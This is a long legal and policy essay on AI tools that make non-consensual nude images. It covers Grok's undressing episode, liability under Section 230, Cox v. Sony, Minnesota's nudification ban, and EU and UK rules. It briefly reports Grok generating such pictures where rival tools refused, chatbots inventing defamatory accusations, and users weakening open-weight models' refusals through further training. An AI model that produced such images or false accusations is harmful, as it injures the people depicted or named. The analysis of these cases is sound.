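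According to Android Headlines, 35 US state attorneys general asked xAI about its preventive measures, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote Grok and misled the public in January about the new limits. It says the paywall "simply made that generation profitable" and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation.

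xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. Its statement, in Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, says that people who try to make such material should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". This is the usual argument for holding only the primary wrongdoer responsible. It is less convincing from a provider whose product kept making the pictures when its rivals refused.

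Neither the Ofcom nor the Commission investigation had produced a ruling on Grok after eleven months, and the two state lawsuits had only just begun. But regulators may have affected xAI's behaviour much sooner. The paywall came three days after Ofcom's first contact, and the wider limits two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia also announced temporary bans that month. Public anger was growing at the same time, so the dates alone can't show what persuaded the company to act.

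### What the developer of an open-weight model can still do

xAI could change what Grok would draw for everyone on X because the model ran on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded it. Filtered training data still has some effect, but other people can train the model further and weaken both that filtering and its refusals. Checks on requests, checks on outputs and watermarks operate only if whoever runs the copy keeps them switched on. The developer has no accounts to suspend.

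Zittrain saw a similar problem with file-sharing software in 2006. Early services had a central website that a court could close, but newer programs connected users directly. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company with no connection to Grok, and Zittrain observed that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. He expected pressure to shift from companies that carry or host content to software developers. Governments might ask developers to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had installed them. He liked this prospect less than the older kind of gatekeeping, and thought control over software would become a point of conflict in internet regulation.

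The provider of a hosted model such as Grok already has the control that Zittrain described. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control, which is one reason researchers and small companies value open-weight releases. A law requiring every developer to keep control of its models would in effect ban these releases, including for the many people who use them for ordinary work.

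Reed and colleagues cite an argument that a party can sensibly be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. The developer of an open-weight model has control before release, when it doesn't yet know who will misuse the model. It may learn about the misuse later, when it can do very little. A duty on the developer therefore has to concern foreseeable risks and precautions before release, such as filtering the training data and testing whether the model will undress people in images.

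Once a model is released, the company that builds an app on it is the next obvious party to regulate. Reed and colleagues note that such companies are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, even though they adapt the model for the setting in which harm occurs. A company that makes a nudification app would also destroy its business by refusing abusive requests, so legislators have to look to the other companies the app depends on.

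### App stores, advertisers and payment firms

Most people who want a nude picture of a classmate won't download a model and set it up themselves. They need an app or website that makes the picture for them, and its owner needs to attract customers and collect payment. App stores, advertising platforms, payment firms and sites that host models can all interfere with this. They can do so without seeing any pictures or asking about consent, because an app's advertisements usually make its purpose clear.

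App stores can do this, but the investigation that found 483 million downloads of nudification apps showed that they do it unevenly. Advertising platforms have had trouble too. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised its nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram, saying the company kept placing ads after Meta removed earlier ones.

Payment firms can put pressure on a whole business. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after payment firms pressed it over its content. A payment firm loses little by dropping any one customer, so it may also demand that a platform remove lawful adult material. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Britain's Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a platform. The court must find the order appropriate and proportionate, so the platform has more protection than it has against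 a private firm's decision.

### Do offenders simply go elsewhere?

Some users move to another site when a host platform stops serving them. MrDeepfakes had 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. When it closed in May 2025, sharing and requests increased on the three other forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. Users also moved more than 5,000 models from Civitai to a rival site, which shows that a committed community can save much of its material.

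Neither case shows that the closures achieved nothing. A count of re-posted models doesn't measure how many pictures people made with them. Some former users may have given up, and they are much harder to find than those who moved to another forum.

The Grok episode suggests that many people are less committed. Nudification tools already existed in December 2025, yet Grok's image output rose fourteenfold when editing strangers' photographs became a public game on X. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been making them elsewhere, an easier tool would have attracted far fewer new requests. The total includes harmless pictures, and some users who got into the habit on X may have moved to other tools afterwards. But convenience and publicity matter to casual users, and the student is probably more like them than like the members of a deepfake forum.

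### Refusing a picture or removing it

Suppose 1,000 students try to make a nude picture of a classmate, and each picture would do $20,000 of harm, or $20 million in all. The provider refuses 90% of the requests, but 40% of the refused students get the picture from another service. If removal after a complaint prevents 30% of the harm from each picture that does exist, the results are:

| Approach | Pictures made | Remaining harm |
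|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | $20 million |
| Removal only | 1,000 | $14 million |
| Refusal only | 460 | $9.2 million |
| Both | 460 | $6.4 million |

With these invented percentages, refusal prevents more harm than removal as long as fewer than two-thirds of the refused students go elsewhere. If 90% of them did, refusal would prevent only 9% of the harm, and removal would prevent much more.

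A provider's refusal also prevents harm that host platforms are unlikely to see. The student might send the picture to six friends in an encrypted chat instead of posting it publicly. The classmate couldn't ask for its removal if she didn't know it existed. When the provider refuses, she doesn't have to search for the picture or describe it to a stranger.

Removal has the advantage of working however the student made the picture, whether with an open-weight model, a foreign app or ordinary photo-editing software. The complaint also gives the platform evidence about consent from the person pictured, who knows whether she agreed.

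Refusal works less well for cloned voices, because a request to read an investment script can look innocent. Political parody is even harder for a provider to judge, because the joke may depend on a caption the user adds afterwards.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect than wrongful removals. A blogger whose video is removed still has a copy and perhaps an audience that will notice, while someone whose request a chatbot refuses has nothing to show anyone and will probably reword it or give up. Providers could let independent researchers test their systems with both lawful and abusive requests, and publish how often the systems refuse the lawful ones and fulfill the abusive ones.

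## When does the law hold a platform or model provider responsible for what users make?

If the classmate sues in an American court, she will probably lose against the social network that displayed the student's picture, because Section 230 protects it from most lawsuits over its users' posts. She has a better chance against the company whose servers generated the picture. The student didn't supply the nude image, so Section 230 may not protect the company. But she would still have to show that the company broke some law, and with a general-purpose image model that may be harder than overcoming Section 230.

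### Section 230 and who created the content

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service can lose this protection for content it helped create, even if a user created most of it.

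A platform keeps this protection even when it knows about the content. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled for America Online against a man who had told the company about anonymous posts falsely claiming that he was selling tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. The classmate's complaint would not make the social network liable to her for damages either, though the Take It Down Act now requires it to remove the picture. Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, among others, which is why copyright complaints had legal force when complaints about nudity did not.

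The word "development" is harder to apply. In 2008 another appeals court ruled on Roommates.com, a website that made people state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children before they could look for a room. The court held that the site had helped to develop those answers, because it required them and used them to filter listings in a way that allegedly broke housing law. The site kept its protection for a comment box where users could write what they liked. Many courts now ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A company that loses Section 230 protection can still win its case, as Roommates.com did in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

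### Is a model's output the user's content?

Under the Roommates.com test, the company that runs the model looks like a developer of the student's picture, because the photograph he uploaded was lawful and the model added the nudity that made the result unlawful. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-composed text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and might not be protected, but the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it should not cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

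A provider would answer that the student chose the victim and asked for a nude picture, and that its model is a neutral tool, like a word processor, whose maker isn't considered the co-author of a libel written with it. This argument is strongest when the user supplies the unlawful content. If he tells a chatbot to turn "my classmate stole a phone" into a poem, the accusation comes from him and the model only puts it into verse. The argument is weaker for the nude picture, because the student gave a short instruction and the model invented the victim's whole body.

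Providers could also argue that liability would make them refuse many lawful requests. That is a good reason for Congress to consider some protection, but it does little to show that the current statute's wording covers content a provider composed.

A case about scam advertisements shows how a court may treat content that a user and a platform both helped to make. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his likeness to sell fake investments. Meta invoked Section 230, but in 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because Forrest had alleged that Meta's advertising software helped determine what the advertisements contained. The judge treated whether the software was a neutral tool as a question of fact. If other judges follow this approach, providers will often have to go through expensive disclosure of evidence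 before they learn whether they are immune.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The claim did not depend on anything a user had published. A claim that an image model should have refused to undress people in photographs is similar.

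### The European hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act gives host platforms weaker protection than Section 230. A host is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly once it does. To be protected from claims for damages, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A sufficiently precise complaint can give the host that knowledge. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload.

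This fits the social network well. The student supplied the picture, the network knew nothing about it, and the classmate's complaint starts the clock.

The exemption fits a model provider poorly in almost every respect. The user didn't supply the picture, and according to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself. EU courts have also reserved it for services whose role is neutral and technical. A rule that waits for a complaint makes little sense if the system produces a new picture for each customer and shows it to nobody else, because the provider may have nothing left to remove by the time anyone complains.

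A company that both hosts and generates content needs a separate analysis for each role. The hosting exemption may protect X when a user uploads a nude picture, but a court could reasonably treat a nude picture that Grok generates and posts in a reply as the company's own. The student's uploaded photograph and his prompts could still count as hosted information if the provider stores them, so the exemption could still cover part of an AI service.

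Even an ordinary host can lose the exemption if the claim concerns personal data. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a false advertisement, posted on a Romanian website, that offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the hosting exemption, in its older version, did not excuse the site from its duties under data protection law. The site had to identify advertisements containing such sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. If courts apply the same reasoning to social networks, European hosts may have to look for fake nude pictures without waiting for a complaint. That duty would be hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring.

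### Cox v. Sony

To hold a company liable for its customers' wrongs, a plaintiff needs a rule that makes helping a wrongdoer unlawful, even if the company has lost its immunity. On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court narrowed that rule for copyright in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

A monitoring company sent Cox, which sells internet access to millions of people, about 163,000 notices linking its subscribers to illegal file sharing. As the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) explains, Cox prohibited infringement, issued warnings and suspended service, but the music companies thought these measures inadequate. In 2019 a jury found that Cox had wilfully enabled subscribers to copy more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each. Stohr, in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright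 Suits (Correct)*, notes that an appeals court threw out the damages but upheld the finding that Cox contributed to the infringement. The Supreme Court then reversed that finding.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and seven joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) sets out the rule. (The law firm had filed a brief on Cox's side for Google, Amazon and other technology companies.) A service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A plaintiff can show such intent in two ways:

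- the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts;
- the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

"Mere knowledge" that customers will infringe is not enough. Cox hadn't encouraged anyone, and internet access obviously has many lawful uses.

The music companies argued that the copyright safe harbour would be pointless if providers that ignored notices were not liable anyway. The Court answered that the safe harbour is a defence and does not create liability. This gives hosts less reason to comply with takedown notices. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice still loses its safe harbour, but the copyright owner must now prove inducement, a service tailored to infringement, or another ground for liability, such as vicarious liability, which applies to a company that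 profits directly from infringement it could control.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but on the narrower ground that the facts did not show it meant to help anyone infringe. She would have kept other common-law routes to liability, including aiding and abetting. According to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026), she wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability".

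### Two opinions applied to two kinds of tool

*Cox* binds courts only in copyright cases. A court deciding a claim about intimate-image abuse could still borrow either opinion's reasoning, with results roughly like these:

| | Majority's rule | Sotomayor's approach |
|---|---|---|
| A general image model that some customers misuse | Not liable, even if the provider knows about the misuse | Probably not liable, because knowing about misuse doesn't show an intent to help |
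| The same model, supplied to an app that the provider knows is a nudification app | Probably not liable, unless the provider encouraged the misuse | Possibly liable for aiding and abetting, if the evidence shows that it meant to help |
| A tool advertised as a way to undress women | Probably liable on both grounds | Probably liable |

The two opinions differ most in the middle row, where the student's case belongs because his app used another company's model. If that company had read complaints about the app and kept charging it for every picture, Sotomayor's approach would let a jury consider whether the company meant to help. Under the majority's rule, the complaints would prove only that the company knew about the problem.

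If the owner of a nudification tool argued that it has a lawful use because consenting adults might use it on themselves, the tool's own advertising would usually defeat the argument. Testimony to Minnesota's legislature quoted one slogan as "Undress Any Girl You Want", which would be very strong evidence of inducement.

Grok is harder to classify. Like Cox, xAI forbids the misuse and suspends some of the customers responsible. But Cox only carried files that its subscribers had chosen, whereas xAI's system generated the pictures. A plaintiff could therefore argue that xAI itself committed the wrong, a claim that neither opinion in *Cox* addresses.

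Other courts may have good reason not to borrow the rule. Thomas relied heavily on the fact that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. That objection wouldn't apply to a state statute that expressly imposes such liability. But the Court reasoned similarly in a 2023 terrorism case, holding that Twitter had not aided an attack merely because it knew that Islamic State supporters used its service. American judges generally seem reluctant to treat a company's failure to stop known misuse as participation in it.

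If the classmate took the original photograph, she probably owns the copyright, and the student may have infringed it by having the app alter her picture. *Cox* would then directly govern a claim that the model provider contributed to his infringement.

### When the chatbot invents the accusation

Defamation suits over chatbots typically don't face the problem of a user who is at fault, because the user asked an honest question. Even so, these suits have gone badly for plaintiffs in the United States.

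The best-known case began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist soon established that the output was wrong. She also found no damages and no proof that OpenAI had been negligent, had known of the falsehood or had recklessly ignored it. She did not rely on Section 230.

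That was an unusually weak case, because only one person saw the accusation and he didn't believe it. Other disputes have ended without a ruling on who is responsible. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine's AI had confused him with a convicted man with nearly the same name, and a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its AI's false statements that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, with Starbuck agreeing to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, and he then sued Google.

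The claim by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is a better test. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If the company can prove it lost those contracts, it won't have Walters's difficulty with damages. Google also can't easily argue that nobody believes its summaries, because it puts them at the top of the page so that people will read them.

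German courts have been more willing to treat the provider as the speaker. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely wrote that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. In 2026, a Munich court also treated the provider as the speaker in a case about AI Overviews.

The contrast comes partly from the remedies the plaintiffs sought. A German claimant who asks only for an order to stop a false statement generally doesn't have to prove fault, while an American who seeks damages for defamation does. So the law can treat a company as the speaker in both countries, and the company can still lose only in Germany. The German order may be hard to obey, because a model that stops making a false claim in answer to one question may repeat it when someone rephrases the question.

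### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Legislatures can avoid most of these uncertainties by regulating the tool directly. Minnesota did so in May 2026, with one opposing vote among 198 legislators. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bans anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from nudifying images for users or letting users do it themselves. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to that person. The law also bans advertising or promoting such services, which could matter to an app store that steers customers towards nudification apps.

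The law took effect on August 1. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If the student's picture caused the classmate $20,000 in actual damages, she could recover up to $60,000 before punitive damages from a company that can probably pay it.

The ban has no exception for consent, and it imposes strict liability, so the classmate wouldn't have to prove that the provider knew or intended anything. Suppose a service receives a million requests from Minnesota, 1% of them to undress someone, and its filters stop 99% of those. The remaining 100 pictures would expose it to penalties of up to $500,000 each, or $50 million in total, no matter how good its filters were by industry standards. A court could impose far less. But a provider that earned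 ten cents from an edit, and expected the state to collect the full $500,000 for one in every thousand violations, would be better off refusing any request with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a forbidden picture.

The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", defined as substantial skill and judgement in shaping the output. Someone can still paint a nude body by hand in Photoshop. How the exemption applies to open-weight models is less clear. Installing one on a home computer takes some skill, but the definition refers to skill in controlling the output, and after installation the user may only have to type a sentence.

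The Minnesota law leaves Section 230 intact. A website that only hosts someone else's tool could try to use Section 230 as a defence. xAI would have more difficulty doing so, like any company whose model composes the picture.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. In the company's view, the law singles out images by their content and prohibits far more than abuse. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* mentions an example from the suit, a picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects to liability without knowledge or intent. By its calculation, reported in TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*, a business whose users made 100,000 such pictures could owe $50 billion.

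In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that a tool is not speech. On this view, banning a nudification feature is like banning lock picks, and the only speech at stake is that of the users who make pictures. The office argued that xAI can't represent those users because xAI's own rules forbid what they want to do.

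This argument goes too far. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* had not written the books he sold, yet the Supreme Court protected him because punishing him would limit what his customers could read. A company that supplies an image generator can make a similar claim, at least for lawful images.

If Grok's pictures belong to the users, as xAI claims in its complaint, xAI looks more like an intermediary and has a better defence under Section 230. If the pictures are xAI's own, its free speech claim may be stronger, but its immunity claim is weaker. Calling Grok a mere tool helps Minnesota in this case but would help xAI in a damages suit.

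The state is more persuasive about why it chose to regulate the tool. Minnesota's lawyers compared relying on removal duties and criminal laws to setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. They quoted the Supreme Court's observation in *Grokster* (2005) that suing every user may be impossible when a widely shared product causes the harm. But Grokster lost because it had encouraged infringement, so the ruling is weaker support for penalising a company that prohibits the misuse.

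The most difficult issue is how much lawful speech the ban affects. The state argued that it doesn't affect satire, because a parody is not realistic enough for anyone to believe. But a photorealistic picture of a shirtless politician can be an obvious joke because of its setting, even if his chest looks entirely real, and the state itself suggested making that kind of picture in Photoshop instead. Its lawyers also accepted that the ban covers a picture that puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo. On that reading, the ban would cover many of the bikini pictures that the Take It Down Act does not, along with many harmless holiday jokes.

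The state pointed out that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is a fair answer for most people, who lose little, but it doesn't help an artist who wants to make something a camera can't.

Neither side gave the court much evidence about what share of the edits covered by the ban are lawful. According to the state's brief, xAI's complaint cited over 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material and 50,000 suspended accounts in 2026. The state treated these numbers as proof of an enormous problem, but they could equally mean that xAI has become better at detecting abuse. A court also can't use them to judge whether the ban is too broad without knowing how many lawful edits it would prevent.

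### What the courts have decided

The courts have not yet decided whether Minnesota's AI nudification ban is constitutional, including whether it violates free speech. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI emergency relief, and on September 4 he refused it a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought that the public interest "tips steeply" towards the state.

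In August the US Department of Justice filed a statement in the case. The department took no position on the injunction, but it argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

xAI appealed, and on October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons. Judges considering such a request normally weigh the appellant's chance of winning, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. It does not reveal whether the judges object to strict liability, to the breadth of the ban or to something else. The same court had refused in February to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, which applies only to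 people who know, or reasonably should know, that they are spreading a fake. No later ruling in xAI's case appears to have become public by early December.

The ban seems to have affected xAI before any court ruled on its constitutionality. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the September decision. xAI has also begun suing users who allegedly evade its safeguards, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company facing large penalties has a reason to pursue the primary wrongdoers itself, though the students among them can rarely pay.

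### The European and British prohibitions

The European Union chose a standard closer to negligence. Its ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material has applied since December 2, 2026. The European Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that national governments and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations.

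According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market or into service if the provider intends it to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards could include filtering training data, refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, and a way for people to report misuse. They should match the state of the art and account for likely attempts to get around them, and the provider has to respond when people find a weakness.

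A provider that blocks 99% of abusive requests could therefore comply, if it fixes the gaps that users report and nobody in the industry does much better. Under Minnesota's law, it would still be liable for each picture that got through. The European rule gives a careful provider less reason to refuse lawful requests, but regulators have to decide what "adequate" means for each system and keep that definition up to date. For open-weight models, corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the developer released the model, so the developer doesn't have to recall every copy, which would be impossible.

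The EU ban also allows a system intended for intimate pictures if the system can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown. The ban covers realistic pictures of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, but not partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so it normally wouldn't cover a fake bikini picture of the classmate. It also wouldn't apply to the student, because the EU's AI Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes. According to the recitals, his conduct is a matter for criminal law.

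Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. A companion offence covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults. The Act became law on April 29, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions came into force on June 29. In August, the official text still listed the offence on child abuse tools as not in force.

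| | Minnesota | European Union | Britain (child abuse tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful provider of a general image model | Liable for each forbidden picture | Complies if its safeguards are reasonable and adequate | Commits no offence if nobody made or adapted the model for abuse |
| Consent of an adult in the picture | Makes no difference | Takes the picture outside the ban | Not relevant |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for each access, download or use | For a large company, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Five years in prison |
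| Status | On hold since October 2 | In force since December 2 | Not in force in August |

The British offence is aimed at people who build tools for abuse, because it covers tools "made or adapted" for that purpose. Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model and trains it further on abuse images would commit the offence before generating any images. Company directors and managers who consent to the offence are guilty too. A person accused of supplying such a tool has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. The operator of a website where users share image models is also exempt if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the tool promptly once it finds out.

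## Does private policing deny people due process?

Someone charged under Britain's new offence can argue in court that they had no reason to suspect what the tool was for, but someone whose picture a social network removes, or whose account a model provider closes, may have nobody independent to hear their case. Due process means fair procedure when a decision could harm someone. The US Constitution guarantees it when a government takes away a person's life, liberty or property. Outside criminal cases, American courts usually decide how much procedure is required by weighing what the person could lose, how much the risk of a mistake would fall with more procedure, and what that procedure would cost the public.

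### What the accused person gets

American law guarantees very different protections to the people in these three hypothetical cases, all of whom may have done nothing wrong. Prosecutors charge a student over a picture that he says his classmate agreed to. A social network removes an adult performer's own photograph after a rival signed a removal request in her name. A model provider bans a photographer because its software mistook her swimwear edits for nudification.

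| | Student in a criminal court | Performer under the Take It Down Act | Photographer under the provider's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Formal charges and time to prepare | None | Only what the contract promises |
| Hearing | A trial, with a lawyer and cross-examination | None | Only what the contract promises |
| Who decides | A judge or jury with no stake in the result | The network, which risks a penalty if it keeps the picture | The provider, which risks a scandal if it keeps the customer |
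| Burden of proof | On the prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | A signed statement of good-faith belief is enough to start a removal | None |
| Reasons | Public charges and evidence, though juries don't explain verdicts | None | Only what the contract promises |
| Appeal | To a higher court | None | Only what the contract promises |

Many companies explain their decisions and offer an appeal form. A trial for every removed post would be disproportionate, since losing a post is much less serious than going to prison. But an account ban can be serious. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google reported him and closed his account, which held his email and family photographs. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google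 refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police report.

A model provider can see the original photograph and the instruction, but it lacks context. The photographer could explain in two sentences that she works for a swimwear shop, so letting users send even a short reply to a human reviewer would prevent some mistakes at little cost.

### What the victim gets

The classmate isn't a party to the student's prosecution. The US Supreme Court said in 1973 that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. US federal law lets victims speak at plea hearings and sentencing, but only after prosecutors have charged somebody. In England and Wales, police charged a suspect in fewer than 5% of the intimate-image offences that Refuge counted. Victims there can often ask for a review of the file after a decision not to charge, but they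 don't get a hearing.

She has more influence over the social network, since her request can bring the picture down before the student says anything. But if the network refuses, the Take It Down Act doesn't entitle her to reasons, an appeal or a lawsuit. Suing under other laws may not get her a trial either. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by child abuse victims who accused Apple of letting offenders store abuse images on iCloud. The judge thought lawmakers should protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that the judge also said the victims "deserve better".

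### Why the Constitution rarely applies to a company

The constitutional guarantee of due process limits governments, and American courts seldom treat a private company as one. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled against Catherine Jackson, whose electricity company had cut off her power without adequate notice or a hearing. The state regulated the company heavily and had approved its general terms, but it had not ordered the company to disconnect her, so the Constitution didn't apply. In 2019 the Court held that hosting other people's speech doesn't by itself make a private body part of the government. The photographer's case is weaker than Jackson's because she can probably find another image editor.

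Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook had to tell users when it removed their posts, give reasons and let them respond. It also had to warn users before suspending their accounts. The court based these duties on contract law, which it interpreted in light of the constitutional rights of both Facebook and its users.

### When officials put pressure on a company

The government can be responsible for a company's decision if officials forced the company to make it. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, so the publishers had to bring the case themselves. The commission had no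 power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because it suppressed books without any court deciding that they were obscene.

An appeals court applied the same principle to payment firms in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had written to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, and both did so within days. Visa said that it had not felt threatened. Judge Richard Posner (the father of Lichtman's co-author) gave this little weight because a company that had given in to a threat would not want to admit it. The court ordered the sheriff to stop pressuring the card companies.

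Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 show when such claims succeed. In *NRA v. Vullo*, New York's financial regulator had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the National Rifle Association had a plausible claim, because officials may criticise a group but may not coerce others into punishing it for its views. An appeals court later granted the regulator immunity from damages. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them six to three, without deciding whether the pressure was unconstitutional. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't show that official pressure had caused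 the removals they complained of and would probably do so again.

These cases matter for the Take It Down Act because the FTC alone decides which platforms to pursue. Its reminder letters before the deadline look like ordinary regulation. But if its chairman hinted to a social network that he would ignore its late removals if it banned his critics, a banned critic who could prove this would have a strong claim under *Vullo*. If the network instead quietly became stricter after a warning letter, the critic would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. The network would have the best evidence and, like the Rhode Island distributor, a good reason to cooperate with the FTC. Courts also rarely review an agency's decision to leave a company alone, so favouritism towards a platform would be hard to challenge too.

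This worry has some basis in practice. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised X, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. FTC* (2025) records that the agency appealed and asked for a stay of the ruling. The number of officials with this kind of discretion is also growing. Morgan Lewis' *State Attorneys General Escalate Online Platform Scrutiny Over CSAM* (2026) reports that state attorneys general, who used to focus on prosecuting individuals over child sexual abuse material, are turning to platforms and AI developers.

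In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo argues more generally that when agencies make large firms police others through guidance and negotiated orders, the public has little say in the rules and courts are unlikely to overturn them. He also sees a possible advantage, because an agency that already regulates a large firm can supervise that firm's policing of others more easily than it could supervise a new class of auditors.

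### When a compulsory search undermines a prosecution

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to have a warrant before it searches private papers, and a court may exclude evidence from an unlawful search. The amendment doesn't apply to a company that searches on its own initiative. But if the government compels the search, the company may become its agent, and the amendment would then apply. American law therefore requires online services to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but expressly does not require them to look for it (Park, 2025).

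Walter Ackerman's case shows how a provider's report can raise the constitutional question. AOL's software compared the digital fingerprints of four images attached to his email with those of known child abuse images, and one matched. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearinghouse for such reports. An analyst there opened the email and viewed all four images without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, concluded that the center was a governmental body, or at least the government's agent, and that it had carried out a search.

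But in *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the Tenth Circuit assumed that the search was unconstitutional and still admitted the evidence, because the clearinghouse had relied in good faith on a law that let it review such material.

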